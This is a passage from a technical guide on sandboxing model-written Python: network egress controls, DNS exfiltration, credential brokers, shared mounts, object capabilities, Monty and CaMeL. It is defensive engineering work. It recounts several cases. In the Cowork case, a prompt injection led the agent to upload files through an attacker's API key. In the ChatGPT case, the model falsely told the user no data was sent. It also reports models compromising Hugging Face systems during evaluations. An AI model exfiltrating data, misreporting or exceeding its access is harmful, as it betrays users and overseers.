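Pyodide is usually best run in the user's own browser, which NVIDIA recommends as an alternative to microVMs. If the sales-file script ran in the customer's browser, code that escaped Pyodide would reach the page's JavaScript, but the browser's sandbox would still keep it away from the customer's files. The company's database password and the other customers' data would be on a different machine.

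JavaScript on the company's main site can act with the customer's login, so a script with hidden instructions could request that customer's other reports. To prevent this, the company should run Pyodide in a frame served from a separate web address that has no access to the login. It should also treat the summary as untrusted, because the customer controls the browser and can change anything in it. Such changes are harmless in a report that only the customer reads, but not in a figure that the company will use to calculate an invoice.

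On a server, WebAssembly suits short calculations with a fixed set of functions. The monthly totals are simple enough if the model writes plain Python and the service supplies the orders as CSV text. If customers expect pandas, Excel files and whatever package the model chooses, a microVM or gVisor will cause fewer problems. Pyodide can also run inside either, but then the outer layer provides most of the protection, and the company may not need the extra interpreter.

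## Network access, credentials and shared files

The sales-file script can do serious harm even if the microVM around it works perfectly. If the reporting service gives the script a network connection, it can send the customer's orders to a stranger. If the service also gives it the database password, it may be able to delete the orders. Neither requires a flaw in the kernel, because the service has already granted the access. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment has, so the company running the service has to choose these as carefully as it chooses the isolation.

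### No network, an allowlist or a proxy

The script that adds up orders needs no network, because the service delivers the sales file and collects the summary itself. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* includes a Docker configuration with no network, so direct connections and name lookups both fail. With this setup, the operator has no list of permitted sites to maintain or get wrong.

The script can still leak data through the summary. If the company's website displays the summary as HTML without sanitizing it, the script could add an image whose URL contains some of the customer's figures. The customer's browser would then send those figures to the image's server when it loaded the page. The website should therefore show the summary as plain text or block images from other sites.

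Suppose customers want their revenue in euros, so the script has to fetch exchange rates from an outside site. The simplest control is a firewall that allows connections only to certain network addresses and ports. It applies to every program in the sandbox, but large websites often change their addresses or share them with unrelated sites. The firewall also can't distinguish a request for an exchange rate from an upload of the sales file.

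A *filtering proxy*, like the one in Claude Code's local sandbox, checks the script's web requests and forwards only the permitted ones. In Anthropic's Docker configuration, the container's only route out is a Unix socket that leads to a proxy on the host. Most programs find the proxy through environment variables, but some ignore them and try to connect directly, which fails.

Encryption limits what the proxy can check. For an ordinary HTTPS connection, the script gives the proxy the site's name, and everything after that is encrypted. The proxy can compare the name with its allowlist but can't read the request. A script may be able to exploit this through *domain fronting*, which means naming a permitted site when it connects and then, inside the encrypted request, requesting a different site on the same servers.

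To prevent this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, check it and encrypt it again. The company must install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept the connection. The proxy could then allow the script to read only one page of exchange rates. But the company has to manage the certificates, and the proxy becomes a valuable target for attackers because it handles every request unencrypted.

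| Arrangement | What it checks | What the script can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing, since no traffic leaves | Put data in its output |
| Firewall allowlist | Address and port | Send anything to a permitted address, including other sites that share it |
| Proxy without decryption | The site name that the script supplies | Send anything to a permitted site, and perhaps reach others on the same servers |
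| Proxy with decryption | The whole request | Misuse the requests that the rules permit |

### What a permitted service can reach

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with a user's files, runs in a virtual machine with an allowlist of domains. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how the firm Prompt Armor got around the list. The list included Anthropic's API domain, and that API can store files. Prompt Armor's attack supplied the attacker's API key and had the agent use it to upload the user's files to the attacker's account.

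The allowlist worked as designed, since the files went to a permitted domain. Its designers had assumed that data sent to a trusted destination could not reach anyone else. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only the virtual machine's own session token, so requests with another account's key now fail.

The same problem arises with any site where strangers can open accounts, such as a code host or a cloud storage service. If the reporting company allows its storage provider's whole domain, a script may be able to upload the orders to an attacker's folder at the same provider.

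A permitted service may also have its own network connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company's models exploited a permitted package service that had internet access, then compromised systems at Hugging Face.

Before permitting a service, the company therefore needs to know what that service can contact and who can read what it stores. The company can avoid this question for the exchange rates by having the reporting service download them once a day and give the script a small file, so that the script again needs no network access.

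### Name lookups as a way out

Programs use the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn a name such as example.com into a network address. A program sends a query to a *resolver*, which the network's operator usually provides. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it forwards the query until the query reaches the server responsible for that domain.

The owner of a domain can read the DNS queries that reach its server, so a script can leak data by hiding it in the name it looks up. If the name starts with a customer's revenue and ends with an attacker's domain, the resolver delivers the figure to the attacker. The script never connects to the attacker's machine, so a rule that blocks outside connections doesn't apply. The reply can also carry a few characters back, so an attacker can send commands over enough lookups.

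ChatGPT's code environment blocked direct connections but still allowed DNS lookups. Check Point Research showed that one malicious prompt could use this gap to leak the user's messages and details from uploaded files. In a demonstration with medical test results, ChatGPT told the user that it had not sent the data anywhere, while the researchers' server was receiving it. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

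Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore had a similar gap, but Amazon did not consider it a defect. AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs model-written code in Firecracker microVMs, and AWS originally described its sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that code in this mode could still look up public domain names. BeyondTrust's researchers used these lookups to send commands into the sandbox and extract the contents of files stored elsewhere in the test account.

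BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it the same month, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. AWS said publicly that its services were operating as expected and that DNS was enabled in Sandbox mode so that code could reach Amazon S3, its file storage service. It advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a private network they configure.

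This explains why some lookups had to work, but S3 needs only Amazon's own domain names. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the sandbox could also look up google.com. According to BeyondTrust's timeline, AWS closed the channel on 15 April 2026, a month after the finding became public, so S3 access evidently did not depend on unrestricted lookups.

In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala (2026) tested the service's network modes in one AWS region on 26 April. Sandbox mode no longer resolved outside names. VPC mode still did, even though his private network had no route to the internet, because Amazon's default resolver for private networks resolves any public name. The outside lookups failed once he added Amazon's DNS firewall with a short allowlist. Gebala did not send data through DNS lookups, but his test shows that switching to VPC mode was not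 enough to block them. AWS had also recommended a DNS firewall, The Hacker News reported in March.

AWS's *Network architecture* notes that a DNS firewall does not stop a program from connecting directly to an IP address. Rules that restrict connections can in turn miss DNS lookups, so a company that allows some network access needs rules for both.

With a filtering proxy, the sandbox doesn't need DNS, because the script gives the proxy the site's name and the proxy looks up the address. The proxy must check the name against its allowlist before the lookup. Otherwise the lookup could leak data that the script put in the name, even if the proxy then blocked the request.

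### Where a script can find credentials

The reporting service can start the script with an empty set of environment variables and add only those Python needs, so that the script doesn't inherit the database password. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* similarly uses a wrapper to keep Claude Code from inheriting cloud, GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Moving the password to a secrets manager doesn't help if the service then copies it into the sandbox's environment. OpenAI warns that agent-written code can still read it there.

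On a cloud server, a script may find credentials even if nobody has put any in a file or variable. Cloud providers run a *metadata service* at a fixed internal address, where programs can request information about the server, which can include temporary credentials for the cloud account. Unit 42 found that AgentCore's metadata service gave such credentials to code inside the Code Interpreter.

The older version of the metadata service answers any simple request, while the newer one requires a session token first. The token helps when an attacker can only trick a web application into fetching an address. It does not stop a script inside the sandbox, because the script can request the token too. AWS made the newer version the default for newly deployed agents in February 2026, but a team that runs untrusted Python should also block the metadata address or ensure the credentials there are of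 little use.

What the credentials give access to depends on the *execution role*, the set of permissions under which a cloud service runs a customer's code. According to AWS's *Resource management*, the role determines which AWS resources a Code Interpreter can access. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit let code read every file in the account's S3 storage, use all its DynamoDB databases and access every secret in its secrets manager.

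Developers can easily give an interpreter more permissions than it needs, because AWS lets it use a role meant for another part of AgentCore. A role meant for an AgentCore gateway, for example, may allow access to stored secrets, which a script that adds up orders does not need. Unit 42 observes that people attach powerful roles to sandboxed interpreters because they trust the sandbox. When BeyondTrust exploited the package-name flaws in Amazon's AgentCore kit, it obtained the execution role's credentials.

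A narrow role also protects against leaks that network rules allow. Gebala points out that code in sandbox mode can still connect to S3, so a script might copy data to an attacker's storage folder if the role permits writing there. He did not test this. The reporting service can avoid the risk by fetching the sales file itself and running the script without a role.

### Credential brokers

Some scripts do need access to a protected service. Suppose customers can ask for a comparison with last year's orders, which are in the company's order system. The company could give the script a key to that system, or it could use a *credential broker*, a program outside the sandbox that keeps the key and makes the authorised request:

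1. The script sends its request to the broker with a token that identifies the current run.
2. The broker checks the token and decides whether this run may make this request.
3. If so, the broker adds the real key and sends the request to the order system.
4. The broker returns the orders to the script, without the key.

Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) describe a similar arrangement for OpenAI's hosted containers in *From model to agent*. The container holds only placeholders, which a proxy replaces with the real secrets when a request goes to an approved destination. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes tokens that work only behind the proxy, so an attacker who copies them elsewhere can do little with them.

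The broker has to decrypt an ordinary HTTPS request before it can add a key. Anthropic's guide describes another option, in which the developer provides a tool for a specific task that makes the authenticated request outside the sandbox. This avoids the decryption, but someone has to write a tool for each service.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company moved credentials out of the sandbox in its hosted agents. Originally, Claude's code ran in the same container as the tokens, so to steal them an attacker only needed a prompt injection that made Claude read its environment. The attacker could then use the tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic considered giving the tokens fewer permissions, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with them.

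Removing tokens from the sandbox is worthwhile, but the broker's keys should still be as limited as possible. A script can ask the broker to do anything the broker's rules and key allow. If the key covers every customer and the broker forwards any query, the script can read another customer's orders without having the key. This is a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less.

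The broker for the order system should take the customer's identity from the run's token and ignore any customer number in the script's request. It should also offer only the operation the report needs, such as reading the orders for a given month.

Sometimes a credential has to stay in the sandbox. OpenAI's agent software needs a key there to connect the environment to OpenAI's service, and the company acknowledges that agent-written code can read it. To limit the damage if the key is stolen, OpenAI gives it permission only to connect environments.

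### Shared files

A *mount* makes a folder from the host available inside the sandbox. If the mount is read-only, the script can't change or delete the original files, which protects the customer's upload from ordinary mistakes. The script can still read everything in the folder and copy it into its output.

Anthropic's guide warns that even read-only access to a project folder can expose passwords in .env files, cloud keys, package-registry tokens and private keys. It suggests copying only the files the agent needs.

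The sales-file service should give each run its own input and output folders and delete both afterwards. If runs shared a folder, a script could read what an earlier customer left there or leave a file for the next run. Python normally looks for modules in the script's own folder before the installed libraries, so a leftover file with the same name as a library could run instead of the library.

The writable folder can be a size-limited temporary filesystem in memory, which disappears when the container stops. A coding agent's user may prefer an *overlay*, which stores the agent's changes separately from the original files. The user can then inspect the changes and decide whether to keep them.

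A script could also replace the summary that the service collects with a symbolic link to the service's password file. The script can't read that file from inside the sandbox, but the service could follow the link on the host and show the password to the customer. The service should refuse links and accept only an ordinary file of a reasonable size.

Developers sometimes mount their whole home directory so that an agent has all their usual settings. This also gives the agent their saved passwords and private keys. If the mount is writable, a script can change the developer's shell start-up files, which is as dangerous as writing a Git hook.

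Mounting Docker's control socket inside a container is even more dangerous. Docker's background service normally runs as the host's administrator, and a program with access to the socket can make it start a container with any host folder mounted. A script in a carefully restricted container could use this to start a second container with access to the host's entire disk, without breaking any of the first container's restrictions.

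Mounting the Docker socket read-only doesn't prevent this, because a read-only mount protects the socket's file from changes but still lets programs send messages through the socket. Anthropic's configuration relies on this behaviour. It mounts the proxy's socket read-only, and the container still uses it to make web requests. The proxy's socket is less risky because the proxy forwards only a few kinds of web request, while access to Docker can give a program control of the whole machine.

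### Installing packages

A model may write a script that needs a package the sandbox lacks, such as a library for an unusual spreadsheet format. Letting the script install it is risky because the sandbox then needs network access and the package brings in code that neither the company nor the model wrote. Some packages run their own code during installation, and any package can do so when the script imports it. The model might also get the package's name wrong, and an attacker may have published a malicious package under the mistaken name.

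Packages can be installed before the untrusted work begins, so that the work doesn't need internet access to install them. According to *Securing Codex CLI* (2026), Codex allows internet access while set-up scripts install packages, then turns it off for the phase in which the model runs commands. The sales-file service should keep customer data and credentials out of the sandbox during set-up, because a malicious package could send them out before the network closes. The package also stays installed afterwards, so it can still tamper with the results.

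A company can instead run its own package server with a limited set of approved packages, so that the sandbox needs to reach only that server. But if the server downloads missing packages on request, code in the sandbox can use it to send requests to the internet. A safer design gives the server no internet access and has a separate process add approved packages in advance.

For most data-analysis services, a prebuilt image is simpler. The company chooses the packages, fixes their versions, tests them together and builds the image on a machine with no customer data. Every run starts from that image and has no network access. If a script imports a missing package, the model can often rewrite the script to use the installed ones.

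A prebuilt image still contains third-party code. AgentCore's Code Interpreter comes with more than 270 third-party packages, and BeyondTrust notes that a compromised one could contact an attacker when a script imports it. The company also has to rebuild its image when a package needs a security update. For the sales-file service, it can limit the packages to pandas, its dependencies, and whatever the service needs to read Excel files.

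## Capability-based designs

In a capability-based design, the sales-file script starts with no access to anything outside itself, and the service gives it a reference to each thing it needs. Most of the measures described so far instead take something away from the script, such as a network card, a password or a system call. A reference is an *object capability* if nobody can forge it and it both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it.

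Spritely Institute's *The Heart of Spritely* illustrates capability-based design with a game of solitaire. The user gives the game one window and one file for high scores. The game can draw in the window, read the keyboard while the window is active, and use that file. It has no reference to the network or to any other file, so it cannot reach them. If the user started the same game in the usual way, it would have ambient authority and could open every file in the user's account.

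### The confused deputy

The standard argument for object capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, recalls that a compiler there kept statistics on how people used its programming language. The statistics file was in a system folder, so the company allowed the compiler to write to any file in that folder. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

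The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the user and the company and could not specify to the operating system which authority to apply.

None of the obvious fixes worked well. If the compiler refused to write user output to the system folder, it might block somebody with a legitimate reason to put a file there. If it protected only the billing file, the folder's other sensitive files would remain exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever the company added another. Tymshare introduced a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. The rule for opening a file contained 14 logical operators when Hardy last wrote it down.

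With object capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to its statistics file, and the user would pass it a reference to the file for debugging output. The user could not pass a reference to the billing file without already having one. The compiler would not need to check file names, because it would never receive any.

The reporting service would repeat Tymshare's mistake if it let the model's script choose the summary's path and then opened that path under the service's own account. Credential brokers carry the same risk.

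Unix has long had something close to an object capability. When a program opens a file, the kernel gives it a *file descriptor*, a number that stands for the open file. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* points out that a process cannot get access to another file by guessing a number. A process could inherit a descriptor or receive one from another process, so a launcher with few rights could open the debugging file and pass the descriptor to the compiler. But ordinary Unix programs also have ambient authority, because they can open files by path.

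In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different mechanisms. Object capabilities still leave some room for confusion, because a deputy that holds references to two customers' reports can write one customer's figures to the other's report.

### How a program gets a reference

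Miller, in *Robust Composition*, uses a programming language called E, in which every value is an object and objects interact by sending messages along references. In the object-capability model, an object can get a reference in only four ways:

- Initial conditions: it has the reference when the system starts.
- Parenthood: an object that creates another object gets the first reference to it.
- Endowment: the creator can give the new object some of the references it holds itself.
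- Introduction: an object that has references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other.

In a capability-based design, a script can use a resource only if it holds a reference to it; knowing the resource's name is not enough. A reviewer can therefore work out the most a script could affect by listing the references it starts with and tracing what other references those objects could pass on.

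Linux uses the word "capabilities" differently, for the separate privileges that make up the administrator's power. A process with the right to ignore file permissions can use that right on any file it can find, so a Linux capability is a smaller piece of ambient authority. CaMeL, a design for protecting agents from prompt injection, uses the word for labels that record where data came from and who may read it, and having a labelled value does not give a program the right to do anything.

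### What the language must guarantee

The four rules are useful only if a program cannot break them. To guarantee this, the language has to meet four conditions, and CPython does badly on them.

| Condition | Why the rules depend on it | CPython |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | A program that can write anywhere in memory can change any object or rule | Fails, because ctypes and some functions in compiled extensions can reach arbitrary memory |
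| References that nobody can forge | Otherwise a program could make a reference from a guessed address | Ordinary Python code cannot do this, but code with ctypes can |
| Real encapsulation | An object must be able to hold a powerful reference without revealing it to its users | Fails, because code can inspect a function's private variables and the frames of its callers |
| No global route to power | A program must not find powerful functions in a place that all code can reach | Fails, because built-ins, the module table and the class tree are open to all code |

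Other languages do better. Miller notes that Java's references cannot be forged and that C++ pointers offer no such guarantee.

Encapsulation is the hardest condition to retrofit to CPython. Tav's experiment and pysandbox both hid revealing attributes, but people kept finding others that were still exposed.

A service that needs CPython can still use object capabilities if it keeps the real objects, such as a table or a report file, in another process. The script runs inside a microVM or similar boundary and sends requests to a trusted program that holds those objects. Python object references do not cross the boundary, so the script cannot reach the real objects by inspecting its own process.

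### The sales-file script with two references

The following pseudocode is for a language that meets all four conditions. The service opens the customer's file, creates an empty report and runs the model's script with references to both.

```text
# The trusted service
orders = read_only_table(uploaded_file)
report = report_writer(maximum_size = 200 KB)
run(model_script, give = [orders, report])

# The script written by the model
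totals = empty table, with every total starting at 0
for each row in orders.rows():
    totals[row.month, row.region] += row.amount
for each month, region, amount in totals:
    report.add_line(month, region, amount)
```

The script has no function that opens files, so it can't use the path of another customer's file to read it. It also can't choose where the summary goes, because `report` already refers to one particular report. The service's developers can check what the script can do by reading the line that calls `run`.

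The service's methods can also give the script too much access through what they return. If each row were a live database object, the script might be able to follow it back to the database connection, so `rows()` should return only text, numbers and dates. E has a check for this called Data, which accepts only values that carry information but no authority.

#### Passing on less

Passing on a weaker version of a reference is called *attenuation*. Suppose the model's script calls a helper program to draw a chart of sales in the north. The script can wrap the table in an object that shows only those rows:

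```text
function only_region(table, region):
    return an object with one method:
        rows(): return the rows of table where row.region = region
```

The helper can read the northern orders but cannot reach the full table, as long as the language keeps the wrapper's variables private. The script can set this limit itself because it passes on only part of the access it already has, so nobody has to change the file's permissions or create an account for the helper.

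In Miller's counter example, a function creates a number and two objects that share it, one that can only increase the number and one that can only decrease it. If a program tries to increase the number through the second object, the call fails because that object has no such method. Miller calls these objects *facets*.

#### Taking access back

Facets also make *revocation* possible, which means withdrawing access after granting it. The service creates two objects that share a switch, gives one to the script and keeps the other:

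```text
function make_revocable(table):
    active = true
    reader = an object with one method:
        rows(): if active, return table.rows(); otherwise fail
    control = an object with one method:
        revoke(): set active to false
    return reader, control
```

When the report is finished, the service calls `control.revoke()`. After that, any code that kept a reference to `reader` gets an error when it uses it, including a helper that received it from the script. Revocation can't recover rows that the script has already read. It also doesn't disable live objects that `reader` returned earlier, unless the service has wrapped those too. Having `reader` return only plain data avoids this second problem.

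Revocation is useful for agents because they often do several jobs in one session. Rashidi describes PORTICO, which issues time-limited permissions and withdraws them when the subtask is complete. This addresses what its designers call lingering authority, where a permission granted for one subtask remains valid after the subtask ends.

### Capsicum

Capsicum applies these ideas to Unix programs. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and Google introduced it in 2010, and FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, now includes it by default.

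In Capsicum, a program opens the files and connections it needs, then calls `cap_enter`, which puts it permanently into *capability mode*. From then on, the kernel refuses system calls that look things up in a global namespace, such as opening a file by its full path or connecting to a network address. The program can still use the file descriptors it already has and any that another process sends it. Its child processes also start in capability mode.

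Each descriptor also has its own set of rights. The reporting service could give the script one descriptor that allows only reading the sales file and another that allows only writing the summary. A descriptor for a folder lets a program open files beneath it but not above it. Folders granted to a WASI program work much the same way.

Capsicum doesn't depend on any of the four language conditions, because the kernel keeps the descriptors outside the program's memory. A script with ctypes can alter anything inside its process but still cannot reach another customer's file. Capsicum also avoids a weakness of seccomp, which cannot read the path passed to a system call. In capability mode the path matters much less, because the kernel looks it up only beneath a folder for which the program already holds a descriptor.

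Python is awkward to run in capability mode because it finds modules by path. A launcher would have to import pandas, and anything pandas might load later, before entering that mode. Programs that open all their files at the start are easier to convert. "Capsicum: Practical Capabilities for UNIX" reports confining parts of Chromium, the browser behind Chrome, by changing about 100 lines of code.

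Developers have ported Capsicum to Linux, but the main Linux kernel has never included it. A Linux launcher can pass descriptors in the same way, but it needs namespaces, Landlock or seccomp to remove the script's ambient authority.

### Starlark

Another approach is to replace CPython with an interpreter that starts with no outside access. Google designed Starlark, a small language that looks like Python, for the configuration files of its build tool, Bazel. Each file must give the same result every time Bazel runs it.

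Starlark programs therefore cannot read files, use the network or read the clock. They can use only the language's basic functions and whatever the surrounding application supplies. The sales-file service could pass the orders to a Starlark program as a list, and the program could add them up and return the summary as text.

Starlark has no classes, exceptions or access to Python packages. It also leaves out `while` loops and normally forbids recursion (functions that call themselves), so every program eventually ends. A program with several nested loops can still run for a very long time, so a service needs a time limit. Starlark suits short calculations, but a model that mostly writes ordinary Python will sometimes use features that Starlark rejects.

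### Monty

Monty is closer to ordinary Python, and the company Pydantic wrote it specifically to run code from language models. It is an interpreter for a subset of Python 3.14, written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, code in Monty cannot open files, read environment variables, make network connections or start programs unless the service arranges it, because the interpreter has no operations for them. By default the code can read the clock and get random numbers from the operating system, but the service can change both.

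Pydantic's *Limitations* lists socket, subprocess, threading and ctypes among the modules that Monty omits because they would breach the sandbox. Monty also lacks several features that make CPython's object graph hard to control. For example, code cannot read a function's attributes, and the built-ins `globals` and `__import__` do not exist.

A script in Monty reaches the outside world mainly through functions that the service supplies. Suppose it calls one named `get_orders`:

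1. Monty pauses the script and sends the function's name and arguments to the service.
2. The service runs the real function in its own process, with its own rights.
3. Monty receives the result and continues the script.

Pydantic's *Monty* demonstrates this with a script that works out how long a chocolate bar could power a light bulb. The service supplies a function that looks up nutritional values, and the script receives only what the function returns.

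The service can also pass in an object, and the script can use only the attributes and methods on that object's allowlists, which are empty by default. In one of Pydantic's examples, the script can withdraw money from an account but can't close it. Restricting an object in this way is called attenuation. Because a harmless method could return a powerful object, a permitted call that returns another object fails unless the service has chosen a policy for that object too.

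The service can share a folder with the script under an invented path such as `/data`. Monty opens the host's folder once and looks up every later path relative to it, so a symbolic link cannot lead outside the folder. Monty also hides the folder's real location from the script.

Pydantic, which sells a hosted version of Monty, measured 0.8 milliseconds to get a new Monty sandbox and run a trivial sum, compared with 195 milliseconds for Docker and 2.7 seconds for Pyodide in Deno. The comparison favours Monty because it uses a process that is already waiting, while the others start from nothing. Some of the advantage is probably real, though, because a small interpreter has far less to load than a container with a full Python installation.

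#### Two rounds of attacks

In spring 2026 Pydantic offered a reward to anyone who could steal a secret from a Monty sandbox. It received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses. Owen Kwan of the security firm Veria Labs extracted the secret in less than 48 hours.

Rust lets developers turn off some memory checks in marked sections of code, and Monty's developers had done so in the code that manages Python objects. That code was safe only if the garbage collector, the part of the interpreter that frees unused memory, never freed an object that was still in use. But the collector did not count a list as in use while Monty was sorting it. An attacker could make the collector free the list, put their own data in its place, and from there run code outside the interpreter.

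This bug broke memory safety, which Monty's object-capability rules depended on, but the rules themselves were not at fault. Pydantic fixed the collector in version 0.0.16 and reviewed the other unchecked sections.

Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that nobody escaped in the second round, which began at the end of May. This is encouraging but doesn't prove much. Pydantic acknowledges that a million and a half requests do not cover everything an attacker might try, and the number of requests is weak evidence of how many skilled people took part.

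### Agents that call supplied functions

Many agents use tools one at a time, with the model reading each result before it asks for the next tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for describing tools to a model and connecting them. An agent with hundreds of tools may have to read all their descriptions before it starts work, and every intermediate result adds more text. To avoid this, developers can have the model write one short program that calls several tools.

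Cloudflare introduced a system of this kind, called Code Mode, in September 2025. It turns descriptions of MCP tools into functions in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript. The model writes a program that calls these functions, and Cloudflare runs the program in an *isolate*, a separate JavaScript environment with its own memory.

The isolate has no general internet access. It receives *bindings*, objects that each connect it to one permitted service, while the credentials for that service stay outside the isolate. A binding is very close to an object capability because it both identifies a service and allows the program to use it. If the sales-file service gave the program a binding for one customer's orders, the program would have no database password and no address where it could send a different request.

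Anthropic described a similar approach, code execution with MCP, in November 2025. It presents each tool as a file of code in a folder. The model searches the folder, reads the files it needs and writes a program that uses them. In Anthropic's example, this reduced the text the model had to process from 150,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to 2,000. A large spreadsheet can stay in the execution environment while the model receives only a few rows.

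This saves money and keeps some private data away from the model, but it does not by itself remove the program's ambient authority. The generated program runs in an environment with a filesystem, and Anthropic says that developers need to provide sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring. If that environment has open network access, the program can bypass the supplied tools and connect directly.

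Version 3.1 of FastMCP, a Python toolkit for MCP, has a similar feature that runs on Monty by default. There, the model's program can reach outside the sandbox only by calling the tools it is given, unless the developer adds another way.

### CaMeL

Object capabilities control which resources a program can use, but not how it combines them. Suppose a customer asks the reporting service to email the monthly totals to an accountant whose address is in the notes of the sales file. The script needs the orders and a function that sends email. Each grant is reasonable, but together they let a script send the orders to a stranger. An attacker who can edit the notes could add an instruction to send them.

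CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tracks data to prevent this. It would handle the request as follows:

1. A model that sees the customer's request, but not the file, writes a program in a restricted form of Python. Text in the file cannot change this program, because the model has not read it.
2. When the program needs the accountant's address, it asks another model to find it in the notes. That model has no tools and can only return a value.
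3. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and its permitted readers. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
4. Before the program sends the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The address came from the notes, which the company doesn't trust, so the interpreter can refuse or ask the customer to confirm it.

The last step is necessary because an attacker can still put a false address in the notes. Separating the two models protects the sequence of actions, and the labels protect the data that passes through it.

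The CaMeL paper tests the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in which agents handle email, banking, travel bookings and workplace messages while some of the data contains planted instructions. With CaMeL, an agent completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% without any defence. An earlier version of the paper reported 67%. CaMeL typically used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent.

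The designers describe the 77% as tasks solved with provable security. The claim holds only if the policies are right and the interpreter enforces them correctly. It doesn't cover attacks that change only the text shown to the user, so a planted review could still make an agent recommend a particular hotel. The designers released the interpreter as research code and warned that it probably contains bugs.

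Some tasks do not fit the design. If a customer asks an agent to carry out the instructions in a document, the planning model cannot write a complete program without reading the document. Information can also leak indirectly, for example if the number of requests a program makes depends on a secret value.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the same separation to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. This is harder because such an agent usually decides what to click only after seeing the page. The planning model therefore writes a program with branches for what might appear. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The loss on AgentDojo was much smaller, so it seems to depend heavily on how much of a task the model can plan in advance. Attackers could still steer the program into the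 wrong branch by changing what appeared on the screen, without adding any instructions.

### What these designs cost

The most immediate drawback is the loss of Python packages. Monty has no third-party packages, so it cannot run pandas. This hardly matters for the monthly totals, since Monty includes modules for CSV files, dates and exact decimal arithmetic, but it is a serious limitation if customers expect statistical models or charts.

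Models can adapt to a smaller language if they get clear errors. Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine Monty for *pydantic-monty investigation* and found that unsupported features generally failed with structured errors. Curiosity's *The language subset* recommends rejecting unsupported code before it runs, because a script that fails halfway may already have changed something. The service could also supply a function that runs a particular pandas operation outside Monty. Pandas would then process a customer's file with all the rights of that outside process, so the process needs its own sandbox.

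A supplied function can also be too broad. A function that reads any path gives the script the whole filesystem, and one that fetches any web address gives it the network. Monty would not block this access, because the service granted it. Agenta, a platform for building language-model applications, made a similar mistake with RestrictedPython. Vulners' *CVE-2026-27952 Agenta has Python Sandbox Escape, Leading to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* reports that Agenta put the whole NumPy package on its allowlist, which let a script escape. Version 0.48.1 fixed the flaw. The service should supply functions no broader than the task requires and check every argument as untrusted input.

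Even a narrow grant allows some harm. A script allowed to write the report can put false figures in it, and an agent allowed to delete old drafts can delete the wrong one. Rashidi found that no access-control or capability paper in the survey addressed harmless-looking actions that go beyond the user's request. Attenuation limits the damage such an action can do. For deletions, the service could supply a function that moves drafts to a folder from which they can be restored.

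Someone also has to design these functions, which is more work than starting a container, particularly for a coding agent whose next task nobody can predict. Hardy found that capabilities replaced so many special mechanisms that his company's systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists. But those systems used capabilities from the start, and he warns that adding them to a traditional system, as most companies would have to do, sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Automation may reduce the work. Rashidi describes AgentBound, which derives permissions for MCP servers from their source code. Someone should still review those permissions, because existing code may use more access than its task requires.

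### Why an outer sandbox is still needed

Monty runs without a container, system-call filter or virtual machine unless the developer adds one. The first successful attack therefore gave Kwan the same access as the surrounding process, including access to its environment variables. A capability-based interpreter is much smaller than CPython with pandas, but any bug that breaks its memory safety can remove all its restrictions.

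Pydantic has since moved Monty into separate worker processes, which start with an empty environment. This keeps the service's secrets out of a worker's memory and stops a crash from bringing down the whole application. Pydantic (2026), describing version 1.7.0, says that a Monty process can never be fully crash-proof against hostile input. A separate process is still a weak boundary against an attacker who can run machine code, because it normally has the rights of the account that started it.

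The service also has to change some of the defaults. Monty uses each worker for up to 1,000 sessions before replacing it, so a script that took over a worker could see later customers' data. Pydantic recommends one session per worker when users do not trust each other. Workers on the same machine have no overall deadline by default. Monty's execution time limit does not count time a script spends waiting for a supplied function, so the service needs to set a deadline as well.

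The *Threat Model* for Hermetic, a small Python project that restricts side effects, recommends treating an operating-system sandbox as the actual security boundary and passing capabilities at the interface. Another option is to run one interpreter inside another. In *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) ran Monty this way, so an attacker who exploited a memory error in Monty would still be confined to WebAssembly's memory. Pydantic's remote version runs the workers on a different machine from the application, so an escape reaches only that machine.

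The outer sandbox does not protect the supplied functions, because they run outside it. An attacker who takes over a worker can send any request that the connection to the service permits, with any arguments. As with a credential broker, the service should therefore set the customer's identity itself, and it should run `get_orders` under a database account that can read only that customer's orders.

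## A worked configuration and how to test it

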